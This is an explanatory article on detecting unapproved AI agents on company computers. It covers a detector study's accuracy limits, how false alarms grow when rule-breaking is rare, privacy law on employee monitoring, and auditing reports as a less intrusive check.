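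### What software can see on company computers

*Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, shows how well software can find unapproved AI agents, programs in which a language model decides on actions such as editing files or running commands. The researchers built a detector for Windows computers that checks running programs, network connections, settings and installed software once an hour, but never reads prompts or documents.

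Agents are hard to recognise by behaviour alone because ordinary programs do the same things. For example, a tool that downloads and installs software connects to the internet and runs commands, as an agent does. The researchers tried two simple rules based on behaviour, and each wrongly flagged 4 of 9 harmless programs. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, flagged none of the nine and found all 12 test agents in at least three of five runs.

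This was a small test on one computer, using artificial agents that were mostly easy to see. The researchers had corrected the detector after an earlier version wrongly flagged one of the nine harmless programs. Even setting that aside, zero false alarms in nine cases is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in three.

The detector can also miss brief or occasional AI use between scans. An agent that used AI on and off showed up in only 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. The detector can't detect AI use on personal devices or agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. It also isn't designed to find chatbots open in a browser, so it would not detect the analyst pasting in her client's file.

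Correctly detecting an AI product on a computer doesn't prove that an employee broke the rules. On the researchers' computer, two background services belonging to AI products appeared as "active" even though they run whether or not anyone uses the products. A manager who treated "active" as proof of use could reprimand someone who hadn't opened the program for weeks.

When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a notice that the employee must acknowledge, and the notice returns after every scan that finds the agent again. This removes the excuse that nobody minds. The detector does not stop the agent, because the researchers think blocking tools would push people towards places where the employer sees even less. They did not measure this effect.

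Nobody seems to have measured how often staff broke AI rules before and after an employer introduced monitoring without other new controls. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested whether the software finds agents, not whether people stop using them. Aona's before-and-after count doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring either, because its client also blocked tools.

The researchers propose a field study that would run the detector silently for a few weeks to learn how common unapproved agents are and how often the detector raises false alarms. An employer could extend this by switching on the notice for a random half of its computers. An accurate baseline would still be hard to get. The restaurant researchers could analyse old sales records, but few firms have equivalent records of AI use. Some countries also require employers to tell staff about monitoring before it starts, so some staff will change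 their behaviour before it can be measured.

### Why false alarms matter when violations are rare

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and its software flags 90% of those who break a rule in a given week and 5% of those who don't. The table shows the flags a manager would receive.

| Employees who broke the rule | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
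| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 35 | 89% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but when only 20 people break the rule, nearly three-quarters of the alerts are about innocent employees, because they far outnumber those who break it. The share of alerts that are correct is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of employees who break the rule, s is the share of them that the software catches, and f is the share of innocent employees it flags.

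Surveys suggest that using unapproved AI is fairly common, so alerts about it might mostly be right. Sending a client's confidential file to a personal account is probably much rarer in any one week, so a larger share of those alerts would probably be false, and a false accusation of this kind would do the most damage. Some employees will also get more false alerts than others. A programmer whose ordinary tools resemble an agent may get one every week and soon learn to dismiss all alerts, including the correct ones.

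The restaurant software avoided this problem by reporting only blatant cases, because its designers knew that false accusations are harmful. If the firm in the example accepted a 50% detection rate to cut false alarms to 0.1%, its manager would see about 10 correct alerts and one false one when 20 people broke the rule, and could take each alert seriously. When an alert is wrong, a question such as "Did you mean to send this?" would do less harm than a reprimand.

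### What monitoring costs in privacy and trust

According to Siegel's dissertation, earlier psychological research found that electronic monitoring mostly harms employees' well-being and attitudes to work but improves their performance. An employer that judges monitoring only by the number of violations would miss this harm. Some of the harm may also appear much later, for instance if good people leave.

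The agent detector records only the names of tools, but *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that hourly records add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. The paper therefore treats who may see the records, and for how long, as part of the system's design. European data protection law requires employers to collect no more data than they need. In France, employers must also tell staff about monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must consult the works council, which represents staff. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to look for a less intrusive method.

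Software that takes a screenshot of the analyst's computer every minute would probably not meet that standard. It would capture her private messages and medical appointments along with any breach, and someone would have to review the screenshots. It would also draw more attention to blind and low-vision staff who rely on AI than to their colleagues.

### Auditing the work instead of the person

To look for unchecked output, a colleague can compare the analyst's report with the client's file. The firm already has both, so it doesn't need to know what was on the analyst's screen. In Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, Pierce makes a similar point about the restaurants. The software used existing sales records, so managers had less need for cameras, and he calls the result "better and less intrusive monitoring".

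This kind of audit also finds wrong figures whatever caused them, and the client needs them all corrected. If the firm picks reports at random, it doesn't single out any employee as a suspect. The reviewer can show the employee exactly which figure is wrong, which is fairer than a score from software she can't inspect.

Looking only for errors, though, is a poor way to find people who never check. Suppose the analyst sends 100 unchecked reports a year, 5% of them contain a wrong figure, and the firm audits one report in ten. On average, it will catch her once every two years. The reviewer would do better to pick three figures from each audited report and ask her to show where they came from. If she has checked them, this takes a few minutes. If she can't find them in the client's file, the firm has evidence that she didn't check, even if all three are right.

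The hospital results suggest that the audits should continue indefinitely and that the analyst should get her own results, because a total for the whole office may not be enough. A firm could probably afford that at three figures a report.

An audit of the report can't show where the client's data went, because a summary from a personal chatbot may look the same as one from the approved tool. To trace the data, the firm needs some technical record. It can limit the record to confidential files leaving the company, tell staff that the record exists, and have a person ask the employee what happened before anyone treats an alert as a breach.
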